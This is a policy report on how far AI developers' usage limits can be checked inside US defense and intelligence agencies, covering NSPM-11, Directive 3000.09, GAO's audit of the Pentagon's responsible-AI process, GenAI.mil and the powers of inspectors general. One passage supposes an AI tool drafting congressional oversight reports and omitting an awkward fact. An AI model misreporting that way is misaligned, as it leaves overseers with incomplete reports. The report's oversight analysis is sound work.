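Under the memorandum, agencies are to form security partnerships with willing companies. These partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, vetting staff and attacking models in joint exercises to find weaknesses. Small Wars Journal compares this with an existing arrangement that places cleared Anthropic engineers at the National Security Agency to help evaluate and harden commercial models. People with that access would also be well placed to check compliance with usage limits, but NSPM-11 does not give them that role.

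A developer that found a breach might also have trouble telling Congress. According to Crowell & Moring, an executive order of November 20, 2026 requires federal contractors to notify the White House immediately of congressional requests about their work with the executive branch, and to follow instructions to withhold communications that officials consider privileged.

### Directive 3000.09 and its rewrite

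Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced it on January 25, 2023.

Under the 2023 text, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone switches it on. A semi-autonomous weapon can attack only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The text also includes a category for autonomous weapons that an operator supervises and can stop.

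The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires all the weapons it covers to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The phrase has no formal definition, and in 2016 US diplomats said it was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. Weapons must work reliably under realistic conditions, but an operator does not have to control them constantly. Certain senior officials oversee development and fielding. The Pentagon has said little about how it applies this process to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

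A weapon's design alone does not determine its category. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the defense company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must approve each attack. A reviewer checking whether a unit had kept to a limit on autonomous killing would need to know how the unit had operated the drone.

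The boundary of a "specific target group" is also uncertain. Suppose a commander sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. According to Just Security, it is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one. A department lawyer and a developer could reasonably disagree about whether a human had selected those targets.

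A language model is more likely to help find or rank targets than to steer a drone. According to Just Security, it is unclear where this kind of software falls under the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. This would subject more uses of commercial models to the directive's reviews.

In a letter to Hegseth about the 90-day deadline for the rewrite, Democratic Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards and hurried reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He asked for answers by June 26, including on AI-generated targeting recommendations. An unnamed department official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". But the 2023 definition of an autonomous weapon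 covers one that attacks without further human action.

Some former officials were less worried. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that the military could be trusted to want reliable weapons. Shanahan thought 90 days was enough for modest changes but not for a sweeping overhaul.

The department must now review the directive every year, which is the directive's first fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS. If a contract defines a usage limit by reference to the directive, that limit could change every year unless the contract specifies which version applies.

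### What is public, secret or unclear

| Document | Due in 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NSPM-11 | Signed June 5 | Public |
| Updated Directive 3000.09 | September 3 | Pending on July 24; unclear whether the department has issued it since |
| Governance policy for AI in national security systems | September 3 | Unclear whether the government has issued it |
| Classified annex | September 3 | Secret by design; unclear whether it is complete |
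| Standard testing methods | October 3, to White House officials | Unclear; publication only "where appropriate" |

All the deadlines have passed, but the documents are not necessarily late. The government could have finished the annex without announcing it. The October deadline required agencies only to send the testing methods to the White House for review, so they could have met it without publishing anything.

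The governance policy could matter most to developers, because it must include implementation and reporting requirements. It is also supposed to match OMB's current civilian rules (M-25-21) "to the extent appropriate". Those rules still require testing, impact assessments and monitoring for high-impact uses, so some of the 2024 safeguards could return through the policy. The annex could add limits or exceptions, and a developer without the right clearances would not know which.

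### The arguments for and against the change

The administration's first complaint was that "undue bureaucracy" had slowed the adoption of AI. NSPM-11 does not name any program that the framework delayed. In May 2026, while the framework was still in force, the Defense Department announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their technology on classified networks. The framework may still have slowed work inside agencies.

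The argument about dependence on suppliers is stronger, because soldiers could be in danger if a company switched off software in the middle of an operation, even for a principled reason. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz), Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, describes the government as a large customer for technology it did not design and cannot replicate. NSPM-11 addresses this dependence by banning kill switches and having agencies buy from several companies at once. Having several suppliers also weakens each developer's bargaining position, since an agency that dislikes one company's limits or requests for logs can turn to another.

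The administration also argued that control over military AI belongs to a chain of command that runs from voters through the president to the troops. Company executives have no comparable democratic mandate. But the chain of command includes the officials whose decisions a reviewer would need to question. Nguyen thinks NSPM-11 leaves open whether the developer, the executive branch, the courts or Congress should decide what counts as acceptable use.

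Several experts saw more continuity than the administration's language suggested. Shanahan did not consider the memorandum "a dramatic break", and Horowitz made a similar point. They have a good case on testing and human responsibility, which both policies emphasize, but a much weaker one on prohibited uses. Horowitz also doubted whether people would trust this White House to carry out the policy, and wrote that human accountability works only if those enforcing it respect institutional checks.

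### How long executive policy lasts

The framework lasted about nineteen months, and its safeguards for high-impact uses were mandatory for only about the last thirteen. The president could end it with a signature, without a vote in Congress or the consent of the developers whose models it covered.

Suppose a developer had dropped its own ban on emotion detection in 2024 because the framework already restricted it. By June 2026 the government's restriction was gone, but the model could still be running on an air-gapped network where the developer could not see or change it. The developer would have to persuade the agency to accept a new limit, with less leverage than it had before delivery.

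A limit written into a contract lasts better than one set by memorandum, because the government can end the contract but generally cannot rewrite it alone. Statutes are even harder to undo, and Nguyen and Horowitz both want Congress to play a larger role. Congress has already legislated on one narrow point. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records a provision on notification of waivers under Directive 3000.09. A new president could not repeal that provision by memorandum, but the department could make it less useful by rewriting the directive so that fewer weapons need a waiver.

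## The Pentagon's responsible-AI process and its inventory of AI uses

When the White House repealed the 2024 framework, the Defense Department still had its own process, called Responsible AI. It began in 2020 and applies to the AI that the department builds and buys, from office software to weapons. Its staff can get access to systems on classified networks that a developer usually cannot see, so a developer might hope that they would also check whether the department follows the developer's usage limits.

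GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, is the fullest public account of the process. According to the report, the department wants Responsible AI to speed up AI adoption while keeping to lawful and ethical principles.

### Principles, tenets and a plan

In February 2020 the Secretary of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI:

- Responsible: staff use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI they develop and use.
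- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- Traceable: staff understand the technology, and its methods, data sources and documentation are open to audit.
- Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests it for those uses.
- Governable: people can detect unintended behavior and switch off a system that shows it.

None of the principles requires a record of what each user asks a system to do. The traceability principle comes closest, but it mainly concerns how engineers designed the system and what data they used. The reliability principle is somewhat like a usage limit, since defining a system's uses implies that other uses are not allowed. This works for a program that finds ships in satellite images, but less well for a language model, because the user decides what the model does with every request.

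In May 2021 the deputy secretary issued a memo with six tenets for putting the principles into practice. They cover governance, trust among the troops who use AI, the AI product life cycle, requirements for new systems, cooperation with allies and other outsiders, and the workforce. The tenet on trust includes real-time monitoring. Under the tenet on requirements, officials should build Responsible AI into the formal statement of what a new system must do.

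The tenets are not binding rules. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, says in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that they come from a memo rather than a department instruction. The people who build AI at the Pentagon still understood them to be important.

A 2022 plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, divided the work into 64 lines of effort and assigned them to offices across the Defense Department. The department's AI office, the CDAO, writes the guidance and policy. The components, such as the military services and defense agencies, carry it out with their own staff and money. One of the first tasks components completed was appointing someone to lead Responsible AI.

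The CDAO also released a Responsible AI Toolkit for voluntary use in November 2023. It contains assessments, templates and software that a project team can use from the first design through to monitoring in the field.

Suppose the Navy wants a language model to help analysts sort intercepted messages. Navy officials would write the requirements. A project team would assess the risks, perhaps with the toolkit, then test the model and plan how to monitor it. The CDAO would have supplied the guidance, but the Navy would do most of the checking on its own project.

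Neither the principles nor the tenets require anyone to check a developer's usage limits. The department's January 2026 strategy treats freedom from such limits as part of Responsible AI, as long as the military application is lawful. A Navy reviewer who followed this policy would have more reason to reject a model with usage limits than to enforce those limits.

### What GAO asked, and what the components answered

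Senators requested GAO's review in a report on the 2025 defense authorization bill. GAO surveyed ten Defense Department components and asked each about one use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the ten were the department's five military services, Cyber Command, Special Operations Command, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Their examples included automatic target-recognition software, tools for processing surveillance, and AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence.

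The survey ran from June 12 to August 14, 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The table lists the main answers.

| Subject | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Oversight bodies | 9 had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | 7 had taken steps to set them up in guidance |
| Risks of using the system in operations | 6 had identified some; 4 had not |
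| Requirements in line with the Responsible AI tenets | 4 said there were none |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | 7 expected it; 3 did not know |

The first two rows are encouraging, but they mostly show what components have written down. A component can name an oversight board in its guidance before the board has reviewed anything. Czyz told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage, which may explain part of the gap between the boards and their activities.

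Almost any military system carries risks, and a team that has identified one has at least looked. The four components that had identified none might have had unusually safe projects, or might not have looked hard enough.

The missing requirements are more worrying, because testers usually check a system against its requirements. If the requirements for a target-recognition program leave out bias, reliability or human control, a tester can pass the program without examining those issues.

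Seven components expected to monitor outputs continuously, which could help a developer if someone kept the results. But people who monitor a model's outputs are often looking for errors or a decline in accuracy. If an analyst used a language model to build accurate profiles of Americans, a monitor looking for those faults would find nothing wrong.

GAO warned that its ten cases cannot show how common these problems are across the department. Even if GAO had drawn them at random, three uncertain answers out of ten would be consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. The respondents were also describing their own projects. The survey still establishes that these gaps exist in some important parts of the department.

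The survey also predates much of the current policy. When the components answered, the 2024 framework was still in force, and the department had not yet launched GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial chatbots. GAO updated its summaries of the cases with information up to March 2026, but the survey can't show how well the process has handled either change.

### The people and the council behind the process

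A 2023 memo authorized ten Responsible AI positions at the CDAO, including an AI ethicist. Only three were filled by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring.

Components depend on the CDAO for guidance and training, so its small staff matters, though it would matter more if the office reviewed every system itself. Components without their own specialists have few people to consult, and officials told GAO that better access to experts would help them apply the guidelines.

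The CDAO as a whole also lost many senior and technical staff during the Trump administration's cuts to the federal workforce. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told DefenseScoop that he was on a "recruiting binge" to rebuild it. The Responsible AI team's vacancies may therefore result from a general staff shortage as well as the office's priorities.

Michael has overseen the CDAO since August 2025, when the department moved it out of the deputy secretary's direct control. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* records that the CDAO was meant to be "empowered" under a 2021 memo. Some analysts feared that the move would bury the office, but Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, describes it in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) as a chance to move much faster. Both views could be right,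 since the change might help the office deliver AI and also make it harder for its staff to object to a project.

Components are supposed to share problems through the Responsible AI Working Council, which dates from May 2021. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four components told GAO that they could have used help with problems they ran into during the gap. The Air Force, for example, was building its own governance structure and had trouble finding out how other components did it.

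The council stopped working for more than half a year, although nobody had abolished it. It is meeting again, but it has no charter that sets its duties or how often it meets, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

CDAO records from April 2026, almost four years after the plan came out, listed 29 of its 64 lines of effort as incomplete, which leaves 35 (about 55%) finished. The percentage is only a rough measure of progress because it counts appointing a lead official the same as a much harder task.

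### Missing tools and opaque models

Bot Mutiny reports that a Marine Corps survey respondent said Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. An Air Force respondent said that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics.

The Marine Corps answer weakens the main reason for a developer to rely on the process. A developer most needs the government's help on classified networks, where it often can't see how its model is used. If the government also lacks tools there, neither can check that use properly. This is one respondent's answer, and other components may have better tools. Reviewers could also do some of the work on paper or test a model on an unclassified network first, but they would learn little from harmless sample data about what analysts later do with secret files.

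The Air Force can see how its staff use a model but may not know how the developer trained it or where it tends to fail. The developer knows more about the model but much less about how it is used, so neither could easily do a full review alone. To judge whether a model is reliable enough for a weapon, for instance, a reviewer would need both the developer's test results and the military's plans for using it.

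Developers could fix part of this by giving cleared government staff more information about their models. They have a commercial reason not to, because their training data and methods are valuable secrets. But a developer that withholds this information cannot reasonably expect the department to review its model thoroughly.

GAO has also found that the department does not systematically collect lessons from its AI purchases. After examining 13 purchases at four agencies, including the Defense Department, GAO recommended that all four require officials to do so, and the agencies agreed. Without such a requirement, one program office might find a way to get better information from a developer, and the next might have to work it out again for itself.

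### The department's response

In its October audit, GAO recommended giving the council a charter and addressing the Responsible AI team's staffing needs. The department agreed to both by email. GAO told NPR that the department had carried out neither by October 22, only eight days after the audit came out. The department did not answer NPR's question about when it would act.

GAO's earlier recommendations have had mixed results. In 2022 GAO asked the department for a more complete AI strategy, and later judged that the 2023 strategy had met the intent of one of its recommendations. The department only partly agreed to set a timeline for defining its AI workforce. In August 2024 it planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026 but said it needed more money. As of September 2025, it had not given GAO a further update.

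GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out the earlier recommendations about the AI workforce and collaboration. But in a January speech, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained about slow staffing and committee cycles, and argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

If the department did everything GAO asked, developers would benefit only indirectly. More staff and regular meetings could improve testing and record-keeping, but neither recommendation would require reviewers to apply a developer's usage limits or tell the developer about a breach.

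### The inventory

A use-case inventory is meant to show which AI systems exist, since no one can review a system they don't know about. GAO defines a use case as a specific scenario in which an agency uses AI. Its example is Maven, a Pentagon project begun in 2017 that finds and identifies objects in images and video so that analysts can concentrate on what looks important.

An entry in this kind of inventory typically covers a system's purpose and some facts about its status, benefits or risks. Little is publicly known about what the Defense Department's own entries contain. An entry for Maven might record that the system identifies vehicles in drone video, but it would not normally show which video an analyst examined on a given day or what a commander did with the result.

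GAO noted in a review of generative AI that civilian agencies have to publish inventories of their AI uses, but the Defense Department does not have to. The civilian rule began with a December 2020 executive order, which excluded AI in defense and national security systems. For those systems, the order pointed to principles that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies had already adopted for themselves. In effect, the department's five ethical principles helped to justify its exemption, although none of them requires an inventory.

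Secrecy is a good reason not to publish some entries, since a list of AI tools for finding submarines would help an enemy, but it doesn't explain why the department would lack a complete list for its own use. The 2024 framework required a yearly inventory of high-impact uses, but that requirement ended with the framework.

The Pentagon had recorded 378 uses of AI by February 2026. CDAO officials told GAO that the count was based on the data they had, that they were seeking more data, and that the real total was probably higher. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), GAO had already told the department to improve its inventory process.

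The figure looks low compared with civilian totals. DHS, a much smaller department, published 158 uses in its 2024 inventory. Eleven civilian agencies that GAO reviewed listed a total of 1,110 that year, up from 571 in 2023. These numbers are hard to compare because one agency may list ten related tools separately while another counts them as one. An earlier GAO review found that civilian inventories were incomplete too, although agencies had to make them public.

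An incomplete inventory still has some value. An inspector general auditing target-recognition software can use it to find programs, and a congressional committee can ask why a known program is missing. A watchdog at the Small Business Administration warned that the agency's weak reporting of AI uses would hinder public and congressional oversight, according to FedScoop. Developers gain less from the Pentagon's inventory, because nobody has to show it to them or tell them which entries involve their models.

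### GenAI.mil and the limits of a list of purposes

The department launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 to give its staff commercial AI models, starting with Google's Gemini. In August 2026 it added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* that 3 million personnel could use them. The platform serves unclassified work.

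GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, had 1.5 million users by June 2026, according to *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026). The article calls them daily users, but later figures make that unlikely. In September, James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said that 1.7 million people had used the platform and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI almost every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure from another senior official that same week. The exact total is uncertain, but all of these counts exceed one million.

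The inventory's 378 entries and GenAI.mil's 1.5 million users measure different things, so the ratio between them is not informative. An inventory could accurately list GenAI.mil as a single entry, with a purpose such as "help staff with writing, research and analysis", and that entry would cover nearly everything its users might type.

If reviewers know what an older program is for, they know most of what it can do. A program trained to find ships in satellite images can't draft a memo or search someone's messages. But users of a general-purpose assistant choose its task. "Summarize documents" could mean condensing a repair manual or a thousand social media posts by a named American. Only the second use might break a developer's limit on surveillance, but both would look the same in the inventory.

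If half a million people each made ten requests a day, and one in 100,000 of those 5 million requests broke a usage limit, there would be 50 breaches a day. The inventory would not show them. To find them, a reviewer would need the requests and answers, or software that searched them for likely breaches.

A senior official said earlier in 2026 that staff had also used the platform to build 100,000 agents. Each agent might have its own purpose, such as checking invoices or sorting job applications. It is unclear whether the department counts each one as a separate use or counts them all under GenAI.mil. Separate entries would make the inventory hundreds of times longer, but with a single entry, a reviewer would learn nothing about any of the agents from the inventory.

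According to Fortune (2026), Michael has described staff using AI to write the oversight reports that Congress requires from the department. The department had to submit about 1,400 such reports in 2020, up from 500 in 2000. AI could speed up this writing without making the reports less accurate. But if an AI tool leaves out an awkward fact and nobody checks the draft, the committee that receives the report may never learn of it.

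So far these figures mostly concern unclassified work, which a developer may have other ways to see. Mazol said the department would also put the most advanced models on its secret and top secret networks and into special access programs, which restrict information to a short list of people. A brief list of purposes would then cover far more classified activity, where at least one component has reported lacking the tools to review AI.

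### How far a developer could rely on the process

The best argument for the Pentagon's responsible-AI process is that it starts early. A project team can change a system's requirements before anyone has spent much money on it, while an outside auditor or a developer usually learns of a problem after deployment. The team can also see classified data, watch the system operate and ask its operators what they need. Someone who understands air defense will spot dangers that a developer's policy staff would miss.

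The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* argues that worries about military AI often rest on a misunderstanding of the Pentagon's guardrails. It says these include human oversight and that staff have used them to guard against catastrophic risks. Some of GAO's results fit this view. Most of the components had oversight bodies, most expected to monitor their systems, and six had identified risks.

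These advantages are real when the department itself wants to find the fault. A commander has good reason to want a target-recognition program that works, and a developer worried mainly about reliability might reasonably trust a well-run military test over its own guess about battlefield conditions. GAO's findings weaken this argument but don't refute it, because the department could hire more people, install the missing tools and write better requirements.

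The Pentagon would find it harder to make its responsible-AI process independent than to fill its vacancies. The Responsible AI team's job includes speeding up adoption and removing policy barriers, and it works under Michael, who wrote the department's case against Anthropic. The department's components review their own projects. By outside auditors' standards, this arrangement would raise doubts about objectivity even if every position were filled.

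Reviewers outside the project have lost capacity too. Hegseth cut the office that oversees realistic testing of weapons by more than half in 2025, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The office was back up to 45 positions by that September, still well below its earlier size.

A developer could get more from the process by negotiating its own limits into a system's written requirements. A military tester can check, log and report on a requirement such as "The system shall not select targets without an operator's approval" without reading the developer's policy. The department would have to agree to the wording, and its January 2026 strategy makes that unlikely for any limit stricter than the law. The approach would also work better for a weapon than for a chatbot, since no test before deployment can cover everything that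 half a million regular users will ask.

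## Inspectors general

The Defense Department's inspector general is more independent than its Responsible AI staff. The office has its own lawyers, auditors and investigators, and it can open an inquiry without a request from the department. The main intelligence agencies have similar offices, and a separate inspector general covers the intelligence community as a whole. Inspectors general are probably the closest thing to an outside auditor that a developer can expect on a classified network.

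### What inspectors general can see

The Inspector General Act of 1978 entitles the Pentagon's office to whatever people and materials it decides it needs. The office reminded several senior officials of this in DoW OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026). (OIG stands for "office of inspector general", and DoW for "Department of War".)

The U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (50 U.S.C. 3033) gives this official direct access to all relevant records, and an agency can't withhold them just because they are highly classified or restricted to a few people. The inspector general can therefore read any log an agency keeps of what its analysts ask a model, but the right of access is much less useful if the agency keeps no log.

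Subpoenas work better against companies than against officials. The intelligence community's inspector general can subpoena documents, but must get government agencies' documents by other means. Under 5 U.S.C. 408, *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General*, the Pentagon's inspector general can also compel testimony from anyone who isn't a federal employee. A Pentagon inquiry into misuse of a model could therefore compel the developer's engineers to testify, but not the government analyst who typed the prompts. In the intelligence agencies, though, an employee who refuses to cooperate can be fired.

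The law requires the intelligence community's inspector general to keep the Director of National Intelligence informed of problems and to tell the congressional intelligence committees about the significant ones. A separate law requires the Pentagon's inspector general to write a report every six months, which the defense secretary must pass on to Congress.

### The power to stop an inquiry

Congress let agency heads block inspector general inquiries into the subjects most relevant to national security AI. The Pentagon's inspector general works under the defense secretary's "authority, direction, and control" on any inquiry that needs information about sensitive operational plans, intelligence, counterintelligence or other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The secretary may stop such an inquiry, deny access to the information or block a subpoena after deciding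 that this is necessary to preserve national security interests.

The Director of National Intelligence can stop an inquiry to protect "vital national security interests", and the U.S. Code gives the CIA director the same power over that agency's inspector general. One of these powers would almost certainly cover an inquiry into how a model chose targets or sorted data about Americans.

Congress must be notified when an agency head uses this power. The Director of National Intelligence must send the reasons to the intelligence committees within seven days, and the inspector general may add comments. The Pentagon's procedure is slower. The inspector general has 30 days to tell the committees that the secretary has intervened, and the secretary then has another 30 days to explain why. Congress could wait two months for an explanation, and a short military operation would be over by then.

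These notices deter interference, since a secretary who stops an inquiry must defend the decision to committees that control the department's budget and policy. But if an inspector general avoids a program because the secretary would probably object, Congress gets no notice, because the secretary has not stopped an inquiry.

### The evaluation of the Pentagon's AI office

In early 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general, acting on its own initiative, began evaluating the CDAO. The evaluation was supposed to cover the CDAO's AI purchases, its strategy and policy work, and its adoption of AI since it was founded, according to DefenseScoop (2024). An evaluation that broad might have looked at particular AI products and how people used them.

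The finished report covers much less. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s* (DODIG-2025-039, November 2024) explains that the evaluators found enough problems with strategy and policy to focus on those alone. They left the purchase and development of AI products for a possible later evaluation.

Most of what they found was overdue policy documents. The deputy defense secretary had ordered a charter for the CDAO by June 1, 2022. Two years later, the charter and the instruction that would set the department's AI policy were still drafts, and the plan to carry out the department's 2023 AI strategy was unfinished. Officials blamed the amount of coordination involved and a shortage of staff to publish policies.

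The delay left it unclear who was responsible for what. More than 60 official documents still assigned duties to the four organizations that had merged to form the CDAO, and the drafts dealt with only six of those documents. The CDAO and the department's chief information officer also disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" meant, and so about which of them was in charge of it. This confusion could matter to a developer, because a reviewer who found that someone had misused a model would need to know which office had to fix the problem.

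The inspector general's first recommendation was to publish the plan for the AI strategy. The second was to sort out the old documents and approve the charter and the instruction. The CDAO neither agreed nor disagreed, but it supplied its plan, and the inspector general closed the first recommendation. An inspector general can't make the department finish a policy, and the second recommendation was still open in June 2026, four years after the charter was due. That month, the inspector general began a follow-up evaluation of old AI recommendations.

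The report shows some independence. The CDAO asked the evaluators to blame uneven use of AI on the department's "siloed structure", and they refused because they had no evidence for it. But they relied on interviews with officials in four offices and a review of documents, and did not test any use of AI against any limit.

### Reviews of Project Maven

Maven, the Pentagon project that finds objects in images and video, has had at least three evaluations. The first, from 2019, is classified. The second, DoD OIG's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022), is public with some deletions. It covers four contracts with two companies and an agreement with Carnegie Mellon University. The evaluators checked whether officials had supervised this work as procurement rules require.

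The evaluators concluded that the officials had supervised Maven well. Its staff met the contractors every week and inspected the algorithms' performance in each round of testing and fielding. The main fault was that the staff had not written down their methods, so their successors might not know how to do the same. The evaluators worked by teleconference because of the pandemic and used no computer-processed data. Working this way, they would not have learned what analysts did with the objects Maven found.

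Of the public reviews, this one comes closest to what a developer wants because it compared people's conduct with the terms of a contract. But the evaluators checked whether contractors delivered what they owed the government. A usage limit is an obligation the government owes the contractor, and the procurement rules in the review did not have officials monitor whether the government met such obligations.

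The third evaluation assessed how well the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery, had absorbed Maven after taking over much of the project in December 2022. The inspectors general of the Pentagon and NGA announced the evaluation in September 2024 and finished it in February 2026. The full report is classified, but NGA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) summarizes it. The evaluation found that NGA had made significant progress and had supplied Maven to the military in line with department policies, but had no formal process for deciding which new capabilities to build first. The inspectors general recommended one.

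That is useful management advice, but the summary does not mention any test of how commands used Maven to choose targets. The classified version may cover more. In March 2026, NGA's inspector general also began two urgent reviews of the agency's support for targeting and for combatant commands, and expected to finish them in May. Their subject matter is classified, so it is unclear whether they involve AI.

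### Reviews of the intelligence agencies

The intelligence community's inspector general picked AI as a subject for review in 2019, according to Federal Times' *Here's how a national intelligence watchdog is improving AI oversight* (2019). In August 2020, the Pentagon's inspector general announced an evaluation of AI at the National Security Agency (NSA), but dropped it in July 2021, Inside Defense reported. The evaluation restarted a month later as a joint project with NSA's own inspector general.

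NSA OIG's *DoD IG and NSA IG Announce a Joint Evaluation* (2021) describes an evaluation meant to compare NSA's use of AI in signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, with the Defense Department's and the intelligence community's guidance on AI. The evaluation could have involved testing actual uses against the government's own limits. The report came out in October 2022, but it is classified.

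Congress then ordered a set of reviews through section 6721 of the 2023 defense authorization act. At NSA, auditors had to examine the agency's efforts to adopt AI, its compliance with the new law, and any barriers to adopting AI faster. They found that NSA could strengthen its governance and oversight of AI, according to NSA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025).

Treasury OIG's *OIA Does Not Have Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) reports that the Treasury's intelligence office had no AI and faced barriers to getting it. DOE OIG's *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy’s Integration* (2024) found that the Energy Department needed to make progress on integrating AI into its intelligence work. Auditors told to look for slow adoption have little reason to look for forbidden uses.

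The table shows how close each review came to the check a developer would want.

| Review | Subject | Did it test actual uses against a limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Maven, 2019 | Classified | Unclear |
| AI data and technology, 2020 | AI governance and data security | No; it tested security controls |
| Maven contracts, 2022 | Supervision of contractors | No |
| NSA's signals intelligence, 2022 | Use of AI compared with government guidance | Unclear; classified |
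| Language technology at defense intelligence agencies, 2023 | Use of the technology | Unclear; classified |
| CDAO, 2024 | Strategy and policy | No |
| Section 6721 reviews, 2024–2025 | Adoption and governance of AI | None reported |
| Maven at NGA, 2026 | Integration and supply to the military | None reported; full version classified |
| Follow-up on AI recommendations, opened 2026 | Progress on earlier advice | Not part of its objective |

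None of the public findings concerns a developer's usage limits. In its October 2026 audit, GAO at least asked components about individual uses of AI, but it relied on their answers.

Inspectors general can also investigate in more detail. In September 2025, the inspector general of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency warned the agency about unauthorized software on its networks and told it to remove the programs or have them vetted. The agency then traced how the programs had got there. The Justice Department's inspector general has reviewed how FBI staff search surveillance databases, which is even closer to checking what someone asked a model. An inspector general could use the same methods to enforce a limit on how a model is used, if the agency kept the prompts and the inspector general had a reason to read them.

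### Whether a broken usage limit is their business

The intelligence community's inspector general may investigate complaints about mismanagement, gross waste of funds, abuse of authority, serious dangers to public health and safety, and violations of laws, rules or regulations. The list does not include breach of contract, which would be Anthropic's complaint if an intelligence agency used Claude for mass surveillance that was lawful but broke the agency's contract with the company.

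Anthropic could still argue that breaking a contract is mismanagement, especially if the government might have to pay damages. On a defense contract, it could also cite 10 U.S.C. 4701, which protects contractors' whistleblowers. The law defines abuse of authority as an arbitrary and capricious use of authority that is inconsistent with the department's mission or with successful performance of a contract. But an official who broke the limit for a considered military reason would have a good reply, particularly now that department policy rejects limits on lawful uses.

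The Pentagon's inspector general can act without settling this argument. The statute lets the office open whatever audits and investigations it "considers appropriate", so it could check compliance with a contract term or properly decline to. Companies normally take contract disputes to the contracting officer, and then to a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims. A busy inspector general might well refer a developer to that process, although a developer without access to the network would have little evidence to bring.

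Whether an inspector general would enforce a developer's limits depends partly on how the contract is written. OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons follows the government's own rules, so a breach would clearly fall within an inspector general's remit. An inspector general has less reason to enforce Anthropic's stricter limits.

### Independence since January 2025

On January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including Robert Storch of the Defense Department, who had released the evaluation of the CDAO about two months earlier. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed, case-specific reasons. The inspectors general instead received brief emails that cited "changing priorities".

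Storch and seven others sued. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes of the federal district court in Washington ruled that the dismissals were illegal, but she did not reinstate the inspectors general because the president could give the required notice and dismiss them again. The law therefore doesn't keep an inspector general in office, though it may delay a removal and embarrass a president.

Later that month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth changed how the Pentagon handles complaints to inspectors general. He told senior officers in a speech that there would be "no more anonymous complaints". Under the new procedures, offices have seven days to decide whether a complaint is credible, must give regular updates on open cases, and are supposed to identify people who repeatedly file frivolous complaints. Hegseth argued that complaints were being used to attack good commanders, and quick decisions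 do help people who are wrongly accused. But a tip about a classified AI system may be impossible to assess in a week, and people on small programs may not report problems if they have to give their names.

Hegseth was himself under investigation when he announced these changes. In March 2025 he had used Signal, a commercial messaging app, to send other officials details of airstrikes in Yemen shortly before they took place. The chat accidentally included the editor of The Atlantic. The senior Republican and the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate.

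The office, led by acting inspector general Steven Stebbins, published its findings in December 2025. It concluded that Hegseth had broken department rules by using a personal phone and an unapproved app for this information, and had created a risk to the mission and to American pilots. It also noted that he had the authority to declassify it. The department's spokesman called the report an exoneration.

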